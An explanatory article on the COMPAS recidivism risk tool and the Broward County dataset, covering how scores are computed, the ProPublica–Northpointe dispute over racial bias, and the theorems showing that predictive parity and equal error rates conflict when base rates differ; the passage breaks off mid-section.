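# The COMPAS recidivism tool and the reduction of race to two groups in fairness benchmarks

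## What is COMPAS, and how did its scores become a public dataset?

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is commercial software that scores people in the American criminal justice system for their risk of committing new offences. Jails, courts, prisons and probation offices use the scores to help decide whom to release, how closely to supervise them and what treatment to offer. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published the scores and arrest records of thousands of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and argued that the tool was biased against Black defendants, which its maker disputes. The records were soon adopted as test data in fair machine learning, which studies how automated predictions treat different groups of people. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the economist Matias Barenstein called them perhaps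 the most widely used dataset in the field. Most of the research uses only two of the six race categories in the records.

Strictly speaking, COMPAS is the name of the tool, and the published records are the COMPAS dataset. A finding about one may not hold for the other.

Tim Brennan, then a statistics professor at the University of Colorado, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Traverse City, Michigan, founded Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, in 1989. Brennan told ProPublica for *Machine Bias*, the article that opened the dispute over COMPAS, that he wanted to improve on a Canadian risk assessment, the Level of Service Inventory, by covering the major theories of why people commit crimes. Northpointe first developed COMPAS in 1998. The founders sold the company to the Toronto conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011, and it now operates as equivant.

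The *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), Northpointe's manual for staff who read the scores, covers two kinds of scale. Need scales describe a person's circumstances, such as money trouble or unstable housing, and help a probation officer draw up a plan. Risk scales predict what the person will do. An agency can choose which scales to use. In 2008 the Broward County sheriff's office, facing an overcrowded jail, decided to score defendants instead of building another jail, and to pass the scores to the judges who decide on pretrial release. ProPublica reported that the county has since scored nearly everyone it arrests soon after booking, except people charged with murder and other capital crimes, who cannot get pretrial release.

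### How answers become a decile score

A COMPAS assessment starts with a questionnaire, in which ProPublica counted 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff answer the rest from criminal records. The questionnaire asks how many of the person's friends take drugs illegally and whether the person agrees that "A hungry person has a right to steal", but it does not ask about race.

Most of those answers are not used to calculate the recidivism score. In 2018, after a journal article had described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs, the company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six inputs and that the great majority of the questions measure needs. The inputs to the general recidivism score concern criminal involvement, the number of arrests, age at assessment, age at first adjudication (the first time a court ruled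 on an offence by the person), drug problems, and vocational and educational problems. Some of these inputs are themselves scales. The criminal involvement scale combines four items, chiefly counts of arrests and convictions, and the vocational and educational scale combines eleven. This presumably explains why Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* lists 25 items for a score with six inputs. The guide's summary of the main factors also includes criminal associates, so it is not certain exactly what went into the version that Broward used.

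The software turns the inputs into a raw score with a linear equation: it multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Northpointe keeps the weights secret, but it did print the form of the equation for a sister score, the risk of violent recidivism:

raw score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × vocational and educational problems + w₅ × history of non-compliance

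Non-compliance means breaking the terms of earlier supervision, for instance by violating probation. The minus signs have a large effect. Northpointe's guide gives the example of a 51-year-old man who ranks in the top tenth for history of violence and was first arrested at 33. His violence risk score is 3 out of 10. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, it would be 8. Age also weighs heavily in the general recidivism score. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the methods paper that accompanied the article, ProPublica's reporters estimated that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", with criminal history, race, sex and later arrests held constant.

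A raw score means little by itself, so the software compares it with the scores of a norm group, a reference population of offenders whom Northpointe assessed earlier. For general recidivism, raw scores in Northpointe's reference data ran from −2.84 to 1.87, with an average of −0.29. Northpointe ranks the norm group from lowest to highest and divides the ranking into ten parts of roughly equal size. A person's decile score, from 1 to 10, is the part their raw score falls into. In the norm group that pools prison, parole, jail and probation cases, the fourth decile ends at a raw score of −0.40 and the fifth at −0.20, so a person with −0.5 gets a 4 and a person with −0.3 gets a 5. COMPAS labels deciles 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high, so the first person is labeled low and the second medium.

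A decile score is therefore a rank. A 7 places a person above roughly 60 percent of the norm group and below roughly 30 percent; it does not mean a 70 percent chance of rearrest. The same answers can yield a different decile if the norm group changes. Northpointe warns in the *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* that a low decile for violence would not necessarily mean a low risk if the reference population were unusually violent. The 2012 version offered eight norm groups, four for men and four for women, and each agency chose its own. The reference data came from assessments that agencies across the United States made between January 2004 and November 2005, so an agency that used those groups in 2013 was ranking people against offenders assessed most of a decade earlier.

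Agencies did not always choose a norm group in advance. Wisconsin's corrections department ranked both its prison and community supervision cases against the pooled group for some time. Staff then drafted a *Comparison of CORE Norm Groups*, based on more than 21,000 of the state's own assessments from 2012 and 2013, to find out which norm group suited those cases best.

### How ProPublica built the dataset

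ProPublica's reporters wanted to compare COMPAS scores with what defendants later did, but nobody had published the recent data they needed. They chose Broward County because it is a large jurisdiction that uses COMPAS in pretrial decisions and because Florida has strong open-records laws. In response to a public records request, the Broward County Sheriff's Office gave them the scores of all 18,610 people the county had scored in 2013 and 2014. The reporters dropped assessments made at parole, probation or other later stages, since the county mainly uses the tool before trial, which left 11,757 people. Each had at least three scores, for recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court, and the reporters analysed the first two.

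The score data did not include whether people reoffended, so the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records, dated up to 1 April 2016, from the website of the Broward County Clerk's Office. They matched these to the scores by first name, last name and date of birth. They added jail records from the sheriff and prison records from the Florida Department of Corrections, which show when people were locked up and so had little chance to commit a new offence outside. Mistyped names cause matching errors. The reporters checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 15 (3.75 percent, plus or minus 1.8 percentage points).

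The reporters next had to decide which arrest had led to each score and which later arrests counted as reoffending. They matched a score to a case if the arrest or charge fell within 30 days of the assessment. A later offence counted if it led to a jail booking, but traffic tickets, some breaches of municipal ordinances and arrests for missing a court date did not count. They used a two-year window because Northpointe had built its general recidivism scale to predict a new misdemeanour or felony within two years of the assessment. Nearly all later work on the dataset tries to predict the resulting label, two-year recidivism. The label is based on arrests, so it misses crimes that never led to one.

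ProPublica then released several versions of the data, and a reader of the research literature will meet all of these numbers:

| People | Who they are |
|---|---|
| 18,610 | Everyone whom Broward County scored in 2013 and 2014 |
| 11,757 | Those scored at the pretrial stage |
| 10,331 | The pretrial group after further trimming by ProPublica |
| 7,214 | Those with a new arrest within two years, or with at least two years of follow-up outside custody |
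| 6,172 | Those among the 7,214 who also have usable information about the original case |

Researchers most often use the last two, which contain 7,214 and 6,172 people. Barenstein found that the rule used to select the 7,214 lets in too many people with a new arrest. ProPublica reached the 6,172 by also removing people whose charge date was more than 30 days from the arrest, people for whom it could find no matching case, and a couple of ordinary traffic offences. It used the larger group for its tables of errors and the smaller one for its statistical models of the score. Two papers that report results "on COMPAS" may therefore use datasets that differ by 1,042 people, even before either makes a decision about race.

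ProPublica published a database, the data files and a notebook of its calculations in a public repository, *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'*. According to *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018), the repository did not include the code that had turned raw arrest, charge and prison records into a single row per person, with a count of prior offences and a yes or no for a new one. Most later users have worked from the finished rows.

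ProPublica assembled the data for one investigation. The survey *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) classes the data as a convenience sample for auditing the tool, drawn from a single county over two years and chosen largely because the records were easy to get. The data include people's names. The *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS) Datasheet*, a structured description that researchers wrote for other users of the data, reports that nobody notified these people or asked for their consent. ProPublica has not updated the files since 2017.

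### Reading the error rates

Because the dataset pairs each score with an outcome, anyone can count how often the two agree. ProPublica labeled every decile score of 5 or more "higher risk" and compared that label with two-year recidivism. It chose this cutoff because Northpointe had written that supervision agencies give more attention to medium and high scores than to low ones.

The comparison yields four measures, which can be defined using an invented group of 100 defendants. Suppose that 40 have a new arrest within two years, 60 do not, and the tool rates 50 as higher risk.

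| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| New arrest | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the group that has the outcome, here 40 percent. It depends only on the people in the group, not on the tool.

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool rated higher risk. Here that is 18 of 60, or 30 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated low risk, which here is 8 of 40, or 20 percent.

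Positive predictive value is the share of people rated higher risk who went on to have a new arrest. Here it is 64 percent, or 32 of 50. The 18 mistaken ratings are 36 percent of all the higher-risk ratings, which is the figure a judge needs when deciding how far to trust a high score. They are also 30 percent of the people who were not arrested again, and a defendant in that group has reason to care about this figure.

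ProPublica found a false positive rate of 32 percent, a false negative rate of 37 percent and a positive predictive value of 61 percent for the 7,214 defendants. The base rate was 45 percent. The dispute over bias began when the reporters calculated these rates separately for Black and white defendants.

### Auditing the score and training on the data

A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as race or sex, across which researchers measure fairness. A benchmark is a shared dataset and task on which they compare methods. A fairness toolkit is a software library that loads such datasets, measures the gaps between groups and applies methods to shrink them. *Demo*, from the documentation of the toolkit Responsibly, shows a single command that loads the COMPAS dataset, carries out ProPublica's deletions and returns the remaining 6,172 rows.

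Researchers who load the dataset use it for two quite different kinds of study. The datasheet lists both the COMPAS score and the record of recidivism as columns that a researcher might treat as the target.

An audit examines how the scores a tool has already produced treat different groups. ProPublica's investigation was an audit, and researchers still carry them out. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) tests the 1-to-10 score, assuming that race, sex and age should have no direct effect on it. The paper estimates how much of the difference between groups remains after accounting for the severity of the charge and the number of prior offences, which it treats as separate routes to the score. The findings of such studies apply to Northpointe's product, at least as Broward County used it in 2013 and 2014.

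The other kind of study trains a new classifier, a model that sorts people into likely and unlikely to be rearrested. Typically, the researcher picks some columns, perhaps age, sex, race, charge severity and number of prior offences, and sets aside part of the rows for testing. An algorithm learns to predict two-year recidivism from the remaining rows. The researcher then measures the model's accuracy and its gaps between groups on the test rows, applies a method meant to narrow the gaps, and measures again. The researcher either leaves out Northpointe's decile score or uses it only for comparison. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), for example, built its own table of 1,954 people and 41 features from the raw Broward records, fitted new models to it and compared their predictions with the COMPAS scores.

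Most benchmark papers use the COMPAS data to test algorithms. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the need to compare new methods with earlier ones on the same data, since earlier papers used COMPAS. They object that much of this work reports good performance without considering how criminal justice operates.

Narrowing the gap in such an experiment does not change Northpointe's tool. Researchers also cannot rebuild the tool from the public dataset, which contains demographic details, criminal history, scores and outcomes but not the questionnaire answers about drugs, schooling and work. COMPAS does not take race as an input, but a researcher who trains a new model on the dataset has a race column available and may well include it, in whatever form the toolkit supplies.

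## Is COMPAS biased against Black defendants?

ProPublica reported in May 2016 that COMPAS is biased against Black defendants. In July, Northpointe analysed the same Broward County records and concluded that it is not. The main figures on both sides are correct, but they support opposite conclusions because the two organisations divided the same counts of people by different totals.

### ProPublica's tables

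ProPublica counted the tool's errors among the 7,214 defendants separately for Black and white people.

Black defendants:

| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,795 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 1,901 |
| Total | 1,522 | 2,174 | 3,696 |

White defendants:

| | Rated low risk | Rated higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 1,139 | 349 | 1,488 |
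| New arrest | 461 | 505 | 966 |
| Total | 1,600 | 854 | 2,454 |

The other 1,064 people, who belong to the remaining race categories, appear only in ProPublica's table for all defendants.

Each rate in the dispute is one cell divided by a row total or a column total:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 805 of 1,795 = 44.8% | 349 of 1,488 = 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 532 of 1,901 = 28.0% | 461 of 966 = 47.7% |
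| Positive predictive value | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63.0% | 505 of 854 = 59.1% |
| Base rate | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51.4% | 966 of 2,454 = 39.4% |

ProPublica based its story on two error rates. Among people who had no new arrest, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among people who had a new arrest, white defendants were about 1.7 times as likely as Black defendants to have a low-risk rating. ProPublica also reported the predictive values and noted that they were similar for the two groups.

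The separate score for violent crime showed the same pattern. Its false positive rate was 38 percent for Black defendants and 18 percent for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38 and 63 percent respectively. It was also a much weaker predictor, since only about one in five of the people rated higher risk had a new arrest for a violent offence.

### The regression and its 45 percent

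Black defendants in the data had more new arrests, so their higher scores might just reflect their records. ProPublica tested this with a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of an outcome, here a medium or high score, change with one factor while the others stay fixed. The regression included race, sex, age (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), the number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony or a misdemeanour, and whether the person had a new arrest in the following two years. With the other factors held constant, Black defendants were 45 percent more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score, and 77 percent more likely to get one for violence.

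The 45 percent figure comes from a comparison with the regression's baseline defendant, a white man aged 25 to 45 with a felony charge, no prior offences and no new arrest. He has an estimated 17.9 percent chance of a medium or high score. An otherwise identical Black man has a 25.9 percent chance, which is 1.45 times as high. If both men have five prior offences, the chances are 45 and 57 percent, so the relative gap shrinks to 26 percent. That is still substantial, and the estimate is statistically very secure.

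The cause of this difference is harder to determine because the regression could not control for the drug, schooling and work problems that also affect the score. If Black defendants in Broward reported more such problems, the tool would give them higher scores than white defendants with the same criminal record, and the difference would appear in the regression as an effect of race. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether a jail should score people on their schooling and work at all.

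### Northpointe's answer

Northpointe had already disputed the analysis in a letter that ProPublica mentioned in its original article. On 8 July 2016 Northpointe published a paper by its own researchers, led by William Dieterich, and said in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

Northpointe's central objection was to the group used as the denominator. A false positive rate is calculated among people who had no new arrest, but a judge or jail officer assessing a new defendant knows the score but not whether the person will be arrested again. Northpointe called such rates "Model Errors" and said they were of no practical use to someone assessing a defendant. It wanted to start from the score instead and count how many of the people rated higher risk had no new arrest. That was 805 of 2,174 Black defendants (37 percent) and 349 of 854 white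 defendants (41 percent), so by this measure a higher-risk rating was wrong slightly less often for Black defendants.

Among defendants with a low rating, 35 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 29 percent of white defendants. So Black defendants had new arrests somewhat more often than white defendants at both the high and low ratings. If the score was biased by Northpointe's standard, the bias favoured Black defendants.

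Northpointe also compared how well the score ranks people within each group, using the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the true positive rate, which is the share of people with a new arrest who were labeled higher risk, against the false positive rate at every possible cutoff. The AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen person with a new arrest has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without one, counting ties as half. Random ranking would get 0.5, and perfect ranking would get 1. Northpointe reported an AUC of 0.69 for both Black and white defendants.

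The company did not dispute the unequal error rates, but called them "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. A larger share of Black defendants than white defendants had new arrests, so a larger share had high scores, and more of those without a new arrest also scored above the cutoff.

In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, the legal scholar Melissa Hamilton (2019) reviewed both sides' texts and reanalyzed the data. She found that each side had picked the measures that suited it, and she was more critical of Northpointe, which had a commercial interest in COMPAS. The company dismissed false positive and false negative rates as the wrong statistics, yet the AUC it relied on is computed entirely from them. She could find no earlier Northpointe document that used the term "Model Errors". In its 2017 guide to COMPAS, the company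 also cited similar false positive and false negative rates across groups in a California county as evidence of fairness. Northpointe's point about what a judge can know at the time of the decision still stands, but its claim that the other rates are irrelevant to fairness is hard to take seriously when the company has itself used them as evidence of it.

### The judge's view and the defendant's

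ProPublica replied the same month. It accepted that a group with more arrests will have more people rated higher risk, and that the score is about equally accurate for both groups from a judge's point of view. But it argued that defendants who will not commit another crime have an interest in not being labelled as people who will. In Broward, such a defendant's chance of getting that label was 45 percent if Black and 23 percent if white. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased for the sentencer, but "from the perspective of a criminal defendant it could be biased". Danielle Citron, a law professor, tied the point to due process, which exists to keep people from being falsely accused.

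One of ProPublica's weaker arguments is that the tool rated 59 percent of Black defendants higher risk when only 51 percent had a new arrest, and rated 35 percent of white defendants higher risk when 39 percent did. ProPublica counted scores of 5 and above as higher risk, but a score of 5 is not a forecast that the person will be arrested, so the share rated higher risk has no reason to match the share arrested. Hamilton repeated the comparison counting only scores of 8 and above, and the tool then flagged 27 percent of Black defendants and 11 percent of white defendants, far below the arrest rates of both groups. The apparent over-prediction for Black defendants comes from ProPublica's choice of cutoff.

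The reply also mistakenly describes 45 percent of Black "higher risk defendants" as misclassified, against 23 percent of comparable white defendants. Those are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who were rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants had no new arrest, and Northpointe bases its argument on these figures.

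One of Northpointe's technical objections was that treating medium scores as higher risk inflates the false positive rate. ProPublica replied in its *Technical Response to Northpointe* that the racial gap becomes starker when only high scores count. Among defendants with no new arrest, 16 percent of Black defendants and 5 percent of white defendants were then false positives. Both claims are true. A stricter cutoff lowers the false positive rate for both groups and halves the gap in percentage points, but it raises the ratio between their rates from about two to about three.

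Northpointe had also said that ProPublica ignored base rates. ProPublica responded by citing its likelihood ratios, which measure how much a higher-risk rating multiplies a person's odds of a new arrest. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, and ProPublica concluded that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That does not follow, and ProPublica's own tables contradict it. Black defendants start from odds of 1.06 (1,901 to 1,795), and white defendants from 0.65. Multiplying these by the likelihood ratios gives odds of 1.70 for Black defendants with a higher-risk rating and 1.45 for white defendants with one. The rating raises the odds more for a white defendant, but a Black defendant with the same rating is still more likely to have a new arrest, by 63 percent to 59.

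ProPublica conceded one error, overlapping time intervals for four people in its analysis of the violence score, and said that removing them changed nothing. It also objected that Northpointe had smoothed its ROC curves, which hides differences between groups when a score can take only ten values. ProPublica still found little difference in overall accuracy. In its analysis that followed people over time, the score correctly ranked 62.5 percent of pairs of white defendants and 62.3 percent of pairs of Black defendants.

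### A test borrowed from psychology

In September 2016 three criminal justice researchers, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, published *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rebuttal from outside the company. They wrote that they were not advocating for COMPAS, but they feared that a bad study would turn policymakers against risk assessment just when it might help to reduce mass incarceration. Lowenkamp worked for the administrative office of the federal courts and had co-written an evaluation that cleared the federal system's own risk tool of racial bias.

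They argued that psychology and education already have an accepted test for this kind of bias, and that ProPublica had not used it. The test asks whether a given score goes with the same outcome in every group. Flores and colleagues applied it by predicting a new arrest from the decile score, age and sex, and then checking whether adding race improved the prediction. Each extra decile multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.30. Being Black multiplied them by 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from no effect, and the score was no steeper a predictor for one group than for the other. The arrest rates at each risk level were close:

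| COMPAS label | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

Hamilton ran nearly the same test without age and sex and found that race did matter a little. At the same score, a Black defendant's odds of a new arrest were 14 percent higher. By the textbook rule this is test bias, and it favours Black defendants, because the score slightly understates their arrest rate. She also found that the gaps between the groups in predictive value, which Northpointe had described as slight, were statistically significant. So the company's claim of parity holds only approximately, but the departures from it do not support ProPublica's claim of bias against Black defendants.

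Flores and colleagues started from ProPublica's smaller file of 6,172 people and dropped everyone who was neither Black nor white, which left 5,278. They explained that ProPublica had discussed bias only between those two groups and that leaving out the others made the analysis simpler. Hamilton also kept only Black and white defendants.

Their paper is most useful, oddly enough, for its tables of false positives and false negatives. They meant these to discredit ProPublica's approach, which in their view forced a yes-or-no prediction out of a three-level scale. They recommended calculating the rates at two cutoffs, and did so:

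| Group and cutoff | False positive rate | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| White, scores of 8 and above | 5% | 20% |
| Black, scores of 8 and above | 14% | 38% |
| White, scores of 5 and above | 22% | 50% |
| Black, scores of 5 and above | 42% | 72% |

The four points lie close to a single curve, which is why the AUCs are nearly equal (0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants in this sample). But Black defendants tend to have higher scores, so the same cutoff puts them further along the curve, where the tool correctly flags more of the people who will be arrested again and wrongly flags more of those who will not. The racial gap that ProPublica reported appears at both cutoffs. The figures here differ slightly from ProPublica's only because this sample is smaller; the toolkit Responsibly gives the same 42 and 22 percent for the same 5,278 people.

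They also criticized ProPublica for testing the recidivism scale on pretrial defendants when Northpointe had developed it for people on probation or parole. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which used the scale that way, but a weak criticism of ProPublica, which was examining what the county did. Another objection was that it is backwards to predict a score from a later arrest. ProPublica had already explained in its reply to Northpointe that the regression was meant to test whether race is associated with a higher score among otherwise similar people, not to forecast anything.

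Flores and colleagues had a stronger case against one of ProPublica's secondary results. ProPublica had found that the rate of new arrests was 3.61 times as high for white defendants with high scores as for those with low scores, but only 2.99 times as high for Black defendants, and concluded that the score performs differently by race. The difference between these ratios narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, even though the sample had more than 10,000 people and trivial differences tend to pass the threshold in samples that large. Flores and colleagues called drawing a conclusion from it "data torturing". Black defendants with low scores also had more new arrests than white defendants with low scores, so the smaller ratio for Black defendants applies to a higher starting rate.

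### Which error matters

Northpointe and ProPublica largely agree on the numbers. Northpointe did not dispute that the tool gave a higher-risk rating to 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. ProPublica itself published the figures showing that the rating was right about 60 percent of the time in both groups. Both accept that Black defendants in the sample had new arrests more often, and both use arrests to measure reoffending. Flores and colleagues list the use of arrests among their study's limitations, since the gap in arrest rates reflects the conduct of the police as well as that of defendants. If Broward officers were quicker to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, a score that matched the arrest rates would count as unbiased by Northpointe's standard and would reproduce the officers' bias.

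Northpointe and ProPublica disagree about which people to compare. Northpointe checks whether people with the same score go on to have the same outcome, and by that standard COMPAS is not biased against Black defendants. ProPublica checks whether people with the same outcome had received the same score, and by that standard it is biased. Researchers writing in The Washington Post (2016) called this "a subtle ethical question", and more data from Broward would not settle it. A better tool would not settle it either, because an imperfect score cannot meet both standards when the groups' arrest rates differ.

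Which standard to use depends on what the score is for. If it is used to ration places in a supervision programme, a 7 should indicate the same risk for everyone. Using it to keep people in jail before trial harms those who would not have reoffended, and in Broward, Black defendants who did not reoffend were wrongly rated as higher risk at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Broward used the scores for pretrial release, so there is a strong case for ProPublica's standard there. Later in 2016, county officials told ProPublica for *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* that they had not changed how they used the scores.

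## Why can the score not satisfy both definitions of fairness?

Researchers call Northpointe's standard predictive parity (equal positive predictive values) and ProPublica's standard equalised odds (equal false positive and false negative rates). In 2016 several teams independently found that a tool making both kinds of error cannot meet both standards when the groups have different base rates. The shortest proof, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), is a single equation that links the base rate, the positive predictive value and the two error rates.

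### One equation for four rates

In the same invented group of 100 defendants, 40 have a new arrest within two years. The tool has a false negative rate of 20 percent and a positive predictive value of 64 percent. Together with the 40 percent rearrest rate, these figures determine the false positive rate.

1. The tool finds 80 percent of the 40 people with a new arrest, which makes 32 true positives.
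2. Those 32 are 64 percent of all the higher-risk ratings. The other 36 percent are false positives, and 32 × 36/64 = 18.
3. Sixty people had no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 18 of 60, or 30 percent.

For any group, write p for the base rate, PPV for the positive predictive value and FNR for the false negative rate. The same three steps give Chouldechova's equation:

false positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

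The false positive rate is the product of three factors: the odds of a new arrest in the group, the number of false positives for each true positive, and the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated higher risk. Redesigning the score cannot change the first factor. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the second and third factors are equal, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion as the odds. This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any yes-or-no rating, including one that a judge makes without software. Unless the base rates are equal, a useful tool can satisfy both definitions only if it has no false positives.

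### What the equation gives for Broward County

ProPublica's counts for the 7,214 defendants fit the equation, as they must:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest | 1,901 / 1,795 = 1.059 | 966 / 1,488 = 0.649 |
| False positives per true positive | 805 / 1,369 = 0.588 | 349 / 505 = 0.691 |
| Share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated higher risk | 1,369 / 1,901 = 0.720 | 505 / 966 = 0.523 |
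| Product: false positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |

Even if COMPAS had the same PPV and FNR for both groups, most of the gap in false positive rates would remain. For all defendants together, the PPV was 61.4 percent (2,035 of 3,317) and the FNR was 37.4 percent (1,216 of 3,251). If both groups had these values and kept their base rates of 51.4 percent for Black defendants and 39.4 percent for white defendants, the equation would give false positive rates of 41.8 and 25.6 percent. This gap of 16 percentage points is about three quarters of the 21-point gap that ProPublica reported.

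The rest of the gap in false positive rates comes from two differences in how the tool performed. It missed 28 percent of the Black defendants who had a new arrest and 48 percent of the white defendants who did, which widens the gap. Its higher-risk ratings were right slightly more often for Black defendants, which narrows it. If the PPV had been equal and the false negative rates unchanged, the false positive rates would have been 48 percent for Black defendants and 21 percent for white defendants.

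The three-quarters figure is an arithmetic result that takes the base rates as given. It does not justify the gap or explain the difference in false negative rates, which the thought experiment removes.

Chouldechova sets out three options, each of which leaves one rate unequal between the groups. The first keeps the PPV equal and lowers the Black false positive rate to the white level. The Black false negative rate would then rise from 28 percent to about 70, and the tool would correctly flag about 610 of the 1,901 Black defendants with a new arrest, instead of 1,369. The second keeps the PPV equal and equalises the false negative rates, which leaves the false positive rates unequal, as in the thought experiment. The third allows the PPV to differ. If both groups had the overall false positive rate of 32 percent and false negative rate of 37 percent, a higher-risk rating would be right for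 67 percent of the Black defendants who got it and 56 percent of the white ones. Chouldechova suggests that the third option may be the best in some cases, since the other two can reduce the harm to one set of defendants while increasing the harm to another.

Chouldechova measures harm by penalties. If a court gave everyone with a higher-risk rating the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum, the average sentences of Black and white defendants who would not have had a new arrest would differ by the gap between the groups' false positive rates times the gap between the maximum and minimum sentences. With a range from no jail time to one year, the Broward rates would give Black defendants in this group about 11 weeks more on average. When Chouldechova applied Pennsylvania's sentencing ranges to the Broward data, the resulting average sentences were longer for Black defendants at every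 level of charge except the most serious, which had few people. The gap in false positive rates also remained among defendants with few prior offences. After she adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds that a defendant with no new arrest had a higher-risk rating were still 1.72 times as high for Black as for white defendants, compared with about 2.6 times before the adjustment.

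### The same conflict for scores

Chouldechova's equation covers yes-or-no ratings, whereas COMPAS gives a score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for scores that state a probability. They start from three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in a group who score 0.6, 60 percent have the outcome, and likewise for every other score and group.
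- Balance for the negative class: people without the outcome have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the positive class: people with the outcome have the same average score in each group.

The two balance conditions correspond to equal false positive and false negative rates. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else.

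The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with no new arrest and y the average score of people with one. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with a new arrest: if ten people score 0.6, their scores sum to 6, and six of them have one. Per person, then, (1 − p) × x + p × y = p, which rearranges to

x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

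If a calibrated score averaged 0.6 among defendants with a new arrest in both Broward groups, it would have to average 0.42 among Black defendants without one and 0.26 among white defendants without one. Those last two averages can be equal only if both groups have the same odds of a new arrest, or if the score predicts perfectly, giving 1 to every defendant with a new arrest and 0 to everyone else.

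Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only if it predicts nearly perfectly or the groups have nearly equal base rates. They use two groups only for simplicity. With six race categories, the conflict arises for every pair whose base rates differ.

*Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points out that a score can be calibrated in each group and still have equal error rates. Suppose half of one group and 40 percent of another will have a new arrest. People in the first group score either 0.80 or 0.20, and people in the second either 0.73 or 0.14. If the scores are calibrated and everyone above 0.5 is labeled "higher risk", both groups have false positive and false negative rates of about 20 percent. But the label then means an 80 percent risk in one group and a 73 percent risk in the other. A judge could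 see this difference in the scores but not in the label alone.

### The price of equal error rates

A court could equalise the false positive rates by setting a different cutoff for each group. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, estimated the drawbacks of doing this in Broward. They used 3,377 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data on violent reoffending and fitted their own model to predict a violent arrest within two years from every available feature except race. Their model ranked defendants slightly better than the COMPAS violence score (AUC 0.75 against 0.73). They then considered a court that detains 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rates medium or high.

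They proved that the court prevents the most violent crime by detaining everyone above a single risk cutoff. In Broward that rule would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32 percent of the Black defendants and 14 percent of the white ones. The best rule that equalises these rates needs a separate cutoff for each group. It releases some higher-risk Black defendants and detains lower-risk white defendants in their place. The estimated costs, compared with the single cutoff, were:

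| What the court must equalise | Detainees who would go free under a single cutoff | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| False positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

The percentages make the numbers look larger than they are. ProPublica's file for violent reoffending, which includes all races, has 4,020 people, 652 of whom had a violent arrest. Even if all 652 were among the 3,377, a 7 percent increase would mean about 30 more violent arrests over two years. In exchange, about 140 of the roughly 1,000 detainees would be different people.

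The estimate also depends on the assumption that detention does the same harm whoever is detained. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that jailing a sole caretaker of children does more harm than jailing someone else. If pretrial detention is generally worse for Black defendants and their communities, which is plausible, separate cutoffs could be right for that reason alone, and the single cutoff would no longer be the benchmark. Separate cutoffs also face a constitutional obstacle, because releasing a Black defendant while detaining an equally risky white defendant would probably trigger strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to government action.

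### Do unequal error rates show unfairness?

The theorems show that one of the standards has to be given up, but not which one. Some philosophers think the choice is easy because fairness never required equal error rates.

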